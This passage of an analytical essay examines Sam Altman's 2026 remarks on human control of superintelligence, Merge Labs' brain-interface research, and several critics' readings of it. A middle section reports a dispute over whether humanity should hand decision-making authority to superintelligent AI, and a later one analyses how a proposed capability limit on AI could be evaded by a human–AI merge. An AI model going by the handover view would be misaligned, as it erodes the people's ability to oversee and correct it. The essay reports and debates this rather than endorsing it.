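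Altman's best-known line of the year came in a 1 May tweet, quoted by Torres, which said OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". In a plan published in June, Altman and Pachocki wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They expected people to keep deciding what is worth doing. They also promised an automated AI researcher and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. None of this requires a brain interface, since people can tell an AI what they think is worth doing by speaking or typing.

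In a 2026 New Yorker article, Altman sounded more like he did in 2017. According to Truthdig, he told the magazine that his "definition of winning" was that "people crazy uplevel" and that an "insane sci-fi future" comes true for everyone. He might have meant implants or uploaded minds, but his words would also fit better medicine and clever software.

On 25 July Altman told the Relentless podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a moment he said he had been waiting for his whole life. Riemer and Peter (2026) dispute that the singularity has arrived in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman also said he was thinking about "the next thing" for the first time in more than a decade. The remarks Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes don't include what the next thing is, but Altman probably did not mean Merge Labs, since he had been looking for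 a new brain interface since about 2023.

### The November dispute over human control

In early November, Altman stressed that humans must keep control of superintelligence, according to Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future*. On 18 November he told the New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agreed that giving up control would be a "terrible idea".

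A week later the news site Axios reported that many people at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, held a different view. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some employees there believed humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and that the same reasoning applies to other decisions that AI makes better than people do.

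Mills contrasted this with a post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI leader, who wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". She also quoted Altman as saying, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Altman had said this earlier in the month, so he was not replying to the report. Neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up democratic legitimacy or self-determination. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reports that he also accused rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting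 humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that he did not address his own earlier remarks. In February he had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though he has also said that there will be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

The two chief executives may disagree less than readers would think from the headlines. Both say that people should govern while they build AI to do a growing share of the work. Neither has explained how people will keep real control over decisions they can no longer understand.

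A merge is one possible answer, and two people in the Axios report have supported something like it. Musk expects superintelligence to leave humans "like pet Labradors", but he backs technology that would amplify the brain so that humans keep an advantage. Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, suggested in 2024 that people might need to fuse with machines faster to keep their grasp on the world. He told Mills that expecting a handover is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles. Altman, who had co-founded a company to connect brains to AI, did not use the argument for a merge in the remarks Mills quotes.

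### Limits that rise with human ability

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They gave human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Altman added on X that he loved technological acceleration, "but I love people more", as WebIndia123's *I love people more* (2026) reports.

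Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes another part of the statement on X, in which Altman said that the limits could rise with confidence in safety measures and "as human capabilities grow". Merge Labs fits most obviously into his policy here, because if brain interfaces made people more capable, AI companies could build more capable AI without widening the gap between AI and people. Altman does not make this connection, and human capabilities could also grow through education or better software.

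OpenAI suggests tracking AI progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but perplexity does not measure how capable people are. If a person's abilities included those of an AI connected to their brain, every improvement in the AI would also count as an improvement in the person. The proposed limit on AI relative to people would then rise automatically and stop restraining anything. The limit works only while people can be distinguished from AI, and a thorough merge would make that impossible.

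Constantin also notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not.

### Silence about Merge Labs

Neither "Our principles" nor the June plan mentions brain interfaces or the merge. Press reports of Altman's podcast and newspaper interviews do not quote him on either subject, though he may have discussed them in passages the reporters left out. At the launch, Core Memory interviewed all the founders except him.

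Altman may have left the talking to the people who run the company. He may also have wanted to avoid drawing attention to his conflict of interest, or thought a merge would sound alarming when many people were afraid of losing control to AI. There is no good evidence for any of these explanations.

### Augmentation or replacement

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction, wrote both the July essay in The Nation and the earlier one in Truthdig, so the two pieces are one critic's view. Neither mentions Merge Labs.

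In The Nation, Torres argues that Altman's promise to augment people contradicts his 2017 essay. Torres accepts technology that improves human life but thinks the merge would replace it with something else. Torres thinks this process has already started, because people are handing their thinking to chatbots. Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of a classmate who had used AI to generate an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. For such students, suddenly losing access to AI might feel like "a serious if reversible form of brain damage".

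The show of hands is weak evidence, since a few well-known cheats could account for most of it. A good reply to the charge of contradiction is that a merge can augment people without replacing them, as when an implant lets a paralysed man speak. The contradiction arises only if merging means becoming digital, and Altman has used the word for much less than that. Torres also writes that Altman's best case has people "enslaved and then eliminated", but Altman describes enslavement as what happens without a merge.

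Torres makes a stronger point about access, expecting the rich to keep the merge for themselves. The likely cost of Merge Labs' gene therapy somewhat supports this worry, although Shapiro told Core Memory that the technology should become "accessible enough" for as many people as possible.

### Survival as extinction

The Truthdig essay goes further and calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist". Altman wants humans and superintelligence to form one team, and Torres argues that humans would have to become digital to do so, because a superintelligence cannot become biological. Torres considers digital people a different species, so *Homo sapiens* would disappear even if everything went well. Torres compares Altman to a surgeon who tells a patient that a painful operation is the only way to make sure she dies young.

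Altman's interest in uploading is the best evidence for this reading. He told the New Yorker in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded, and he later signed up with Nectome. The "crazy uplevel" remark adds little, because "disembodied digital minds" is Torres's interpretation of it.

If everyone uploaded their minds, the biological species would end. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends largely on whether uploaded people would be the same people, and so could survive the end of the species, or only copies of people who had died. Torres has other objections that do not depend on this question, including the danger that a ruler who never aged could torture digital people forever.

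But the argument applies much better to Nectome than to Merge Labs. Merge Labs' method needs a living brain, because it detects blood flow and proteins that living neurons make. Also, an image with a resolution of 100 microns could not show the connections between individual neurons, which anyone trying to copy a mind would presumably need. Altman may hope to be uploaded one day, but the company's known research would do little to make that possible.

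### Fewer minds instead of more

*The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, questions an assumption it finds in Altman's essay, which puts all humans and all machines on a single team, and in most discussion of the subject. The assumption is that both will multiply without limit. The commentary suggests that very advanced technology might instead lead people to combine with one another, leaving fewer separate minds.

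The commentary's examples come mostly from fiction. In Greg Egan's story "Closer", two lovers swap bodies and finally fuse into one digital being. In Grace Walker's 2025 novel *The Merge*, a government effectively forces couples to put both minds into a single body. The commentary also points to physical processes in which small things combine into larger ones.

Novels can show that an idea is imaginable, but they are poor evidence of what people would choose, and the way particles stick together is no evidence at all. Altman also does not predict in his essay how many minds there will be. Still, the commentary is right that his argument has a gap. "One team" could mean billions of people who cooperate or a few minds that have absorbed the others, and Altman does not say how a merge would protect someone who wanted to stay separate from other people as well as from AI.

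### A new way to use ChatGPT

Some critics see Merge Labs as a commercial project to make OpenAI's products easier to use. The blog post *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), published the day after the launch, argues that Altman disguises investment pitches as prophecies. Buntz had already described the company as chasing "thought-to-ChatGPT dreams", and Bowden calls OpenAI's investment "circular", presumably because OpenAI's chief executive helped found Merge Labs. Ars Technica, writing about Altman's statements in general, says many seem like "hustles" or "pitches".

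OpenAI's and Altman's own statements are better evidence of their motives than these writers' opinions. In its launch statement, OpenAI described brain interfaces as a way to use AI, and Altman has said that he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond. Bashkansky sketches a possible 2030 in which AI companies train their models to work directly with encoded thoughts from Conduit, a rival of Merge Labs, without first turning them into text. If OpenAI did this with Merge Labs' signals, customers might find it difficult to switch to another company's chatbot.

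The main problem with the commercial reading is the schedule. Blania expects the research to take many years, and a company that wanted more people to use ChatGPT soon would improve microphones or glasses before it tried to deliver genes to neurons. Altman also reportedly owns no equity in Merge Labs. The commercial reading explains OpenAI's interest fairly well, but only as a long-term bet, and it doesn't explain why the founders chose such a difficult technology.

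### Patients first

The founders who spoke to Core Memory described a medical company that would gradually expand into offering new abilities "if people want them", as Norman put it. His and Aflalo's earlier work at Forest Neurotech supports this account, since it shows that they were interested in patients before Merge Labs.

But Blania's account of the company's origins begins with AGI rather than an illness, and the founders have not named the illness they will treat first. Norman's continuum also leaves open what the company would do if the best treatment and the best consumer product required different devices.

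### How later events could test the readings

The critics do not make forecasts about Merge Labs, but each reading implies something about what the company would do:

| Reading | What Merge Labs would do | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Nation: replacement presented as augmentation | Build devices that take over more of their users' thinking, and sell them mainly to the rich | Affordable devices that leave decisions to the user |
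| Truthdig: the end of the species | Start work on preserving or copying whole brains | Continued work on devices that need a living brain |
| Foundation for American Innovation: fewer minds | Connect people's brains to one another, and later combine them | Devices that connect each person only to a computer |
| Commercial: a route to ChatGPT | Build in OpenAI's models and hurry towards an external device for healthy people | Equal access for rival chatbots, or long investment in treatments that have nothing to do with AI |
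| Founders: medicine, then enhancement | Run trials for a particular illness, publish the results and wait for a good safety record | Sales to healthy people before any patient has benefited |

The illness Merge chooses for its first human trial would reveal more about its aims than the decision to start with patients, which even a purely commercial company would need to do. A trial for depression or tinnitus would suggest that the founders are pursuing the medical uses that suit ultrasound best, whereas a trial of typing or speech would fit both the medical and the commercial readings. If the device reaches healthy customers, the clearest test of the commercial reading will be whether it works as well with Claude or Gemini as with ChatGPT.
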